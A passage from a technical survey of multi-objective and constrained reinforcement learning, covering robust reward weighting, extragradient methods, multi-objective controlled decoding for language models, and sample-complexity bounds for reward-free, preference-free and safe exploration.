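Sengupta and colleagues also warn that violations can cancel out when averaged across rounds. A robot that should stay in the middle of a corridor could alternate between a policy that always veers left and one that always veers right. The average would meet the constraint, although both policies are unsafe. Their remedy counts only the excess over each budget, so that unused budget in one round cannot offset excess in another. If the average excess is close to zero, most rounds must have nearly met the constraints, and the designer can pick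 a good one. But this makes the penalty nonlinear in the occupancy measure, so the learner faces a harder problem than ordinary reinforcement learning. The learner must also be able to return a randomised policy, because the best policy within the budgets may have to randomise.

### Utilities beyond weighted sums

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues extended the game to any utility that depends on the occupancy measure, such as a score for exploring many states, with an opponent that can change the utility's parameters. Unknown reward weights and cost budgets are both linear special cases. Their main algorithm has the opponent take several gradient steps, then updates the policy's parameters with a single gradient step.

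The guarantee is weaker than the one for averaged play. After $K$ policy updates, the policy's parameters approach a stationary point at a rate of $1/\sqrt K$. Small changes no longer help at such a point, but it may not be the best policy. The theorem also requires the payoff to curve strictly downwards in the opponent's parameters. A weighted sum is linear in its weights, so a designer would have to add a small quadratic penalty that pulls the weights towards a central guess.

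For utilities without this curvature, gradient steps can cycle, so Liu and colleagues use the extragradient method. Each player takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, then uses that gradient to step from the original position. In the simplest example, one player chooses $x$ to minimise $xy$ while the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. With steps of size 0.5, each ordinary gradient step multiplies the distance from the solution at (0, 0) by 1.12, so the players spiral outwards. Each extragradient step multiplies that distance by 0.90, so they spiral inwards.

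In one experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, to be helpful within a limit on harmful output. The objective fell and levelled off, as the theory predicts. They did not compare the resulting model with a model trained by another method.

### Language models and the least satisfied reward

Developers of language models often score answers with several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety, without knowing how to weight them. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) play the game while the language model generates text, so it needs no retraining. For each objective, a separate value function predicts the final reward from a partial answer. The program repeatedly samples several candidate continuations, finds the worst weights for them and appends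 the continuation with the highest value under those weights.

The underlying problem includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. For fixed weights $w$, the best policy multiplies the original probability of a continuation $z$ by $\exp(\beta\,w\cdot V(z))$ and rescales, where $V(z)$ lists the predicted rewards and $\beta$ sets how far the model may move. Substituting this policy into the game leaves a convex problem in the weights alone:

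$$\min_w\ \log\,\mathbb E_{z}\big[\exp(\beta\,w\cdot V(z))\big].$$

The expectation is over the original model's continuations. With ten objectives there are ten unknowns, and the program has to evaluate the candidates only once, however many times it updates the weights.

On several alignment datasets with up to ten objectives, the method had a higher worst-case reward and win rate than the baselines, as measured by both the reward models and a language model judge. It needed little more computation than ordinary controlled decoding, which steers the model in the same way but doesn't search for the worst weights.

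The theory requires sampling from the reweighted probabilities, but the practical algorithm picks the single best continuation. It may therefore pick a continuation that serves one objective and neglects another, which is the problem Park and colleagues found with greedy policies at the worst weights. Later continuations can partly correct this, because the algorithm computes new weights each time. The algorithm also balances the objectives within every answer. A developer who needs balance only on average across many prompts might get higher rewards overall by letting some answers favour one objective and some another.

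*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which also concerns language models, treats a single learned reward model as uncertain. It argues that the worst-case value is not always the right benchmark and uses regret instead.

### Practical difficulties

Averaging the policies from a thousand rounds gives a mixture of up to a thousand neural networks, which averaging the networks' parameters would not reproduce. Such mixtures also arise without unknown weights. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) optimises a single known utility, and its guarantee also applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds.

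A designer can shorten the list afterwards with a small linear program that uses the stored policies' measured returns and costs to choose new shares for them. The earlier limit of one policy per budget plus one per corner of the weight set also applies here, so five networks would be enough for the warehouse problem, which has four constraints and one known reward. The program favours policies that measured well by chance, so the designer should test the chosen mixture on fresh episodes.

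Approximate training is harder to detect. If the agent's policy falls short of the best response in each round, the guarantee falls by the average shortfall. Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for their method, including the case where an approximate solver also decides which weights are consistent with the expert. Such a solver can accept two weightings and reject their midpoint, so the accepted set may not be convex, but the method still works with a slightly larger error. These results assume that the designer knows the size of the shortfall, which nobody does with a deep network. If the agent in the three-action example never discovers $a_3$, the game settles on $a_1$ 40% of the time and $a_2$ otherwise, with a guarantee of 1.2. The weights and constraint multipliers look as if they have converged, and the designer cannot tell from the training record that 1.4 was possible.

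The agent also violates the constraints during training. In the cycle above, it plays $a_1$ in two rounds out of five, and each time the cost is two and a half times the limit. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine each of those rounds is a real violation. Sengupta and colleagues suggest giving the regulator slightly tighter limits than the true ones. In the example, a limit of 0.35 would leave a margin for error in the final mixture and lower its guarantee from 1.4 to 1.35, but the agent would still exceed the true limit whenever it played $a_1$ during training.

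## How much data is needed to serve every weighting

A designer who doesn't know an environment's transition probabilities has to estimate them from data. If the agent gathers this data before anyone sets the reward weights, it needs enough to find a good policy for any weights. When the designer knows the reward measures and has a simulator, the amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of measures. Cost budgets can increase the amount needed, depending on whether the agent may exceed them slightly.

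Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $m$ the number of reward measures, each between 0 and 1 per step. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, or $1/(1-\gamma)$ in a discounted problem. Most of this work does not normalise returns, so they range from 0 to $H$. The largest permitted loss is $\varepsilon$. With $H=20$, $\varepsilon=1$ is 5% of that range. The bounds below omit constants and minor logarithms unless stated.

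### Four targets and two kinds of guarantee

Wang distinguishes four things that a learner might prepare for:

| Target | Known while gathering data | Rewards to serve afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One reward | that reward | that reward |
| A finite list | all $m$ rewards | each reward on the list |
| Every weighting | all $m$ rewards, but not the weights | every weighted average of them |
| Any reward | no reward | every reward between 0 and 1 |

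A guarantee can hold for each weighting separately or for all of them at once. Suppose that for any weighting fixed in advance, 95% of possible datasets lead to a good policy. The bad 5% may be different datasets for different weightings. If the failures at 1,000 weightings were independent, almost no dataset would work for all of them. This matters when users choose their weights after looking at the results, because they may choose a weighting for which the dataset leads to a bad policy. Wang therefore requires that, with high probability, a single dataset gives a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best for every weighting and every starting state.

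Researchers also count data in different units, either episodes or simulator queries. In an episode, the agent begins at a starting state and takes $H$ steps. A query returns one next state for any state and action the learner chooses. The two counts are not comparable. An episode yields $H$ transitions, but the agent must reach a state before it can learn about it. Many results stated in episodes also let the transition probabilities change from step to step, which gives the learner $H$ times as many to estimate.

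### Exploring before the reward is known

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, studied the case where any reward may be specified after exploration. Their agent first practises reaching each state at each step, using an ordinary learning algorithm with a reward of 1 for arriving there and 0 otherwise. It then gathers data by repeatedly running one of the resulting policies, picked at random. The planner estimates the transition probabilities from this data and can plan for any reward.

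The agent can ignore a state at a given step if no policy reaches it with probability above $\varepsilon/(2SH^2)$. There are $SH$ combinations of state and step, and the loss from acting badly after reaching any one of them is at most $H$. The total expected loss is therefore at most $SH\cdot H\cdot\varepsilon/(2SH^2)=\varepsilon/2$.

The method needs about $S^2AH^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, regardless of how many rewards it is later given. Jin and colleagues prove that every method needs at least about $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ for one reward known in advance. Preparing for any reward therefore raises this minimum by a factor of $S$, because the learner must accurately estimate the expected value of the next state for every way of assigning values to the $S$ possible next states, rather than for only one.

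Rewards that are weighted sums of a few known measures form a much smaller class than all possible rewards. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, call exploring to serve every such weighting preference-free exploration, and solve it with about $\min\{m,S\}\,SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With $m=3$ measures and $S=100$ states, the factor $\min\{m,S\}$ is 3 instead of 100.

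During exploration, their agent sets all reward weights to zero and collects only a bonus, which is larger for actions it has rarely tried. When a user names weights, the planner adds a smaller bonus to the weighted reward and plans with the stored data. Because the exploration bonus is larger, the average planning error after $K$ episodes is at most a constant times the average exploration error, which is about

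$$\sqrt{\min\{m,S\}\,SAH^3/K}.$$

Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $K$ gives the number of episodes.

### A finite list of rewards

Learning each of $m$ rewards separately multiplies the data by $m$. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, need only about $SAH^3\log m/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for a list that the learner knows beforehand. Their algorithm keeps one model of the transitions for all the rewards and works in phases. In each phase, the learner

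- computes an optimistic estimate of the best return for each reward, draws rewards at random and runs the policies that look best for them;
- runs the same policies again to collect fresh data, and uses it to compute a cautious estimate for each reward;
- draws a reward more often in later phases if its two estimates are far apart.

The last step uses multiplicative weights, the opponent's rule in the repeated game against the reward weights. The learner needs about $H\log m/\varepsilon$ phases of $SAH^2/\varepsilon$ episodes each, so the bound is the product of the two. Chen and Zhang also prove a lower bound with $\min\{\log m,S\}$ in place of $\log m$. For lists longer than about $e^S$, preparing for every possible reward takes less data than their method.

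Earlier methods for lists had a similar leading term plus a second term proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. The smallest such second term, $S^2AH^4/\varepsilon$, exceeds $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is above $1/(SH)$. With 20 states and $H=20$, this threshold is 0.0025 on a scale that runs to 20, so the second term dominated at almost any accuracy a designer would ask for. However, the earlier methods had a harder task because they explored without seeing the rewards.

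### Every weighting of known rewards

A good policy for each reward on a list may still leave some weightings badly served, since a compromise policy can be best at weights in between. Wang shows that serving every weighting nevertheless adds only a logarithmic factor. In a discounted MDP with a simulator, the number of queries needed is about

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\{S,\ \log(em)\}.$$

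Here $\log(em)$ is 1 plus the natural logarithm of $m$, with $e$ about 2.718. Going from 10 to 1,000 objectives raises it from 3.3 to 7.9, a factor of about 2.4. Earlier simulator bounds were proportional to $m$, so they grow a hundredfold over the same range. The cap at $S$ rarely matters, since with 20 states it takes effect only above about 180 million objectives.

The learner queries every state-action pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities and plans with the estimates. The hard part is proving that this works for all weightings at once. One approach is to require accuracy for a list of reference rewards dense enough that every weighted reward is within about $\varepsilon/H$ of one of them, but the length of the list multiplies the data needed by about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$.

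Wang instead uses a series of lists, each twice as fine as the one before. The proof approximates the requested reward on each list in turn, starting from a reward of zero, and writes the optimal return as a sum of increments between successive approximations. It then bounds the estimation error in each increment.

Moving to the next list roughly quadruples the logarithm of the number of reference rewards. The learner has to guard against more possible errors, which doubles the error bound for an increment of a given size. But successive approximations are also twice as close together, which halves the standard deviation of the increment, so each list adds about the same error. Only about $\log_2(16H/\varepsilon)$ lists are needed, or 9 when $H=20$ and $\varepsilon=1$. Nearby weightings thus share most of their data, and the learner needs extra data only for the small differences between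 them.

Wang proves that the logarithm is unavoidable by constructing MDPs where each action eventually leads to one of $d$ outcomes with unknown probabilities. Each subset of outcomes has its own objective, which rewards reaching any outcome in that subset. A learner that can serve all $2^d$ objectives must have learned enough to reconstruct the whole distribution over the $d$ outcomes, and $d$ is proportional to the logarithm of the number of objectives.

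This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues, who state a lower bound on the number of episodes that grows with $\min\{m,S\}$. Wang finds an error in its proof. When the weights sum to 1, the actions in the hard example differ by at most $2\varepsilon/m$ in weighted return, too little to force the learner to tell them apart. The stated bound also cannot hold in general. Running Chen and Zhang's algorithm on a sufficiently dense list of reference rewards would serve every weighting with about $SAH^5\log m/\varepsilon^4$ episodes. If $H$ and $\varepsilon$ stay fixed while $m$ and $S$ grow together, this number eventually falls below the stated bound.

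| Work | Rewards served | Unit | Data needed, times $\varepsilon^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | any | episodes | $S^2AH^5$ |
| Wu and colleagues | every weighting | episodes | $\min\{m,S\}\,SAH^3$ |
| Chen and Zhang | a list of $m$ | episodes | $SAH^3\log m$ |
| Wang | every weighting | queries | $SAH^3\min\{S,\log(em)\}$ |

These bounds show how the amount of data needed grows, but they are poor estimates of the amount itself. For 20 states, 4 actions, 10 objectives, $H=20$ and $\varepsilon=1$, Wang's formula without constants gives about 2 million queries. With the theorem's explicit constants and 95% confidence, it gives 5.4 quadrillion. A second theorem, which covers any reward and provides the cap at $S$, gives 2.8 trillion. The second theorem's bound, which is the smaller of the two guarantees for a problem this small, doesn't depend on the number of objectives.

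### The price of meeting a budget exactly

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, consider one known reward, one budget and a simulator. If the final policy may exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$, about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ queries are enough, the same as with no budget. If it must meet the budget exactly, the number rises to

$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

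and they prove a matching lower bound. The Slater constant $\zeta$ is the gap between the budget and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve.

Requiring exact feasibility therefore multiplies the data needed by $H^2/\zeta^2$. In the three-action example, the normalised budget is 0.4 and $a_2$ has zero cost, so the factor is $1/0.4^2=6.25$. With a budget of 0.04, it would be 625.

The extra data lets the learner keep its safety margin small. The learner has only an estimate of each policy's cost, so it must plan for a tighter budget than the real one. Each unit of tightening lowers the return by about the Lagrange multiplier, which can be as large as $H/\zeta$. To lose no more than $\varepsilon$ of return, the learner must keep the margin to about $\varepsilon\zeta/H$, and it has to estimate costs to that accuracy. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, so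 this requirement multiplies it by $H^2/\zeta^2$.

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) uses the same tightening for several budgets. For long-run averages, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a lower bound that also contains $1/\zeta^2$.

### Staying within the budgets while exploring

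With a simulator, the learner can try unsafe actions without harm. Li and colleagues' October 2026 work on safe multi-objective learning instead requires every policy the agent runs to meet the budgets, even during exploration. They use the same smooth Tchebycheff objective as Kubo and colleagues, and measure each gap from slightly above the best return possible within the budgets. The agent knows one strictly safe policy and that policy's costs, but nothing else about the transitions, rewards or costs.

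Before each exploration episode, the algorithm proposes a policy that visits poorly understood states and actions. It also computes an upper bound $\bar c$ on the policy's expected cost. If $\bar c$ exceeds the budget $b$, the agent follows the safe policy, whose cost is $c_0$, with probability

$$\frac{\bar c-b}{\bar c-c_0},$$

and the proposed policy otherwise. In the three-action example, the safe policy is to play $a_2$ forever. At first the agent knows only that a cost cannot exceed 1, so it follows the safe policy in 60% of episodes. Once the upper bound falls to 0.5, 20% is enough.

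This gives zero violation with high probability, but only in expected cost, so single episodes can still exceed the budget.

After $T$ exploration episodes and $K$ planning iterations, the policy's value on the objective is within about

$$\varphi H^4S^2\sqrt{A/T}+H/\sqrt K$$

of the best possible, apart from terms that shrink faster. The factor $\varphi$ is the square of the largest possible cost divided by the safe policy's slack, $b-c_0$, for the tightest budget. It is 6.25 in the example. For a given accuracy, $T$ grows with $\varphi^2$, so halving the slack multiplies the number of episodes by 16. Halving $\zeta$ in Vaswani and colleagues' bound multiplies the data by only 4, but their learner does not have to stay safe while sampling. Qiu and colleagues' earlier method, which has no budgets, also needs exploration proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and has no such factor. Li and colleagues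 state their guarantee for one preference at a time, although the confidence bounds behind it do not depend on the preference.

If the agent knows a safe policy but not its costs, it can run that policy until it has estimated the costs well enough, and never exceed the budgets in expectation. If it knows no safe policy, it must first find one and may exceed the budgets while searching, but the total violation stays below a constant, however long the agent explores afterwards.

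### Naming both the weights and the budgets afterwards

Li and colleagues' agent needs the budgets before it explores, but *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) lets the designer set them afterward. Its agent first explores without a reward, and can exceed the later budgets while doing so. Once the constraints are given, the planner plays a repeated game that needs one extra episode per round to estimate the current policy's returns. With $d$ measured quantities, the total is about $\min\{d,S\}\,SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and the final policy may violate the constraints by up to $\varepsilon$.

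If the learner has a simulator and small budget violations are acceptable, a standard argument shows that the same data suffice for every weighting and every budget. The learner queries each state-action pair $n$ times. With high probability, the absolute errors in each pair's estimated next-state probabilities then sum to at most about $\sqrt{S/n}$. This changes the expected value of the next state by at most about $H\sqrt{S/n}$, and the resulting errors accumulate over about $H$ steps. The estimated model therefore gives every policy's total on every reward and cost to within about $H^2\sqrt{S/n}$. About $S^2AH^4/\varepsilon^2$ queries reduce this error to $\varepsilon/2$.

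For any weights and budgets, the planner can then solve the constrained linear program on the estimated model, with each budget loosened by $\varepsilon/2$. The resulting policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best feasible return and exceeds each budget by at most $\varepsilon$. For the 20-state problem above, this guarantee takes about 490 million queries with all constants included, thousands of times fewer than Wang's bounds give with their explicit constants. Wang's bounds grow more slowly with problem size, so they are smaller for large enough problems.

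Wang's theorem might reduce the data further. If 1 minus each cost is treated as an extra reward, any combination of weights and multipliers becomes a weighting of the $m$ original rewards and the extra ones. The same dataset then supports an approximate joint coverage set, with only a logarithmic factor for the added costs. But mixing the policies correctly also requires knowing each policy's expected cost, and the theorem bounds only the loss in weighted return. None of the theorems in this section combines logarithmic growth in $m$ with budgets chosen after the data is collected.

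If violations are unacceptable, no fixed amount of data is enough for every budget. The designer might choose a budget barely above the lowest achievable cost, and Vaswani and colleagues' lower bound grows without limit as the slack $\zeta$ shrinks to zero. The designer therefore has to guarantee a minimum slack in advance. To explore safely, the agent could stay within the smallest budget the designer might choose. If that budget is 0.1 instead of 0.4 in the three-action example, the agent can try $a_1$ only a quarter as often.

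These guarantees also assume that the weights and budgets stay fixed during a run. *BECON* argues that when both drift, a single multiplier for all situations is too restrictive.

### Enough data, too many policies

Listing the policies can still be impractical when there is enough data to serve every weighting. In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, computing the list for eight unknown reward values took 22 hours on average, even with known transitions. By contrast, the factor $\log(em)$ in Wang's data bound is 3.1 for $m = 8$ objectives.

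Wang's learner stores the estimated model and plans when a user names weights. The proof uses enormous lists of reference rewards, the finest of which has about $10^{47}$ members in the 20-state problem with 10 objectives. The learner never builds these lists. The planner needs only one member near the user's reward, and it can find one by averaging about 756,000 objectives drawn at random according to the user's weights, since at least half of such averages are close enough. Each user then requires one such search and one ordinary planning problem.

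Planning on demand is less useful when a controller must respond immediately, or when solving for one weighting means training a language model. The planner then needs a short list of policies in advance, and more data does not shorten that list. More data also cannot help with problems that are hard even when the environment model is known exactly, such as finding the best deterministic policy under a budget.
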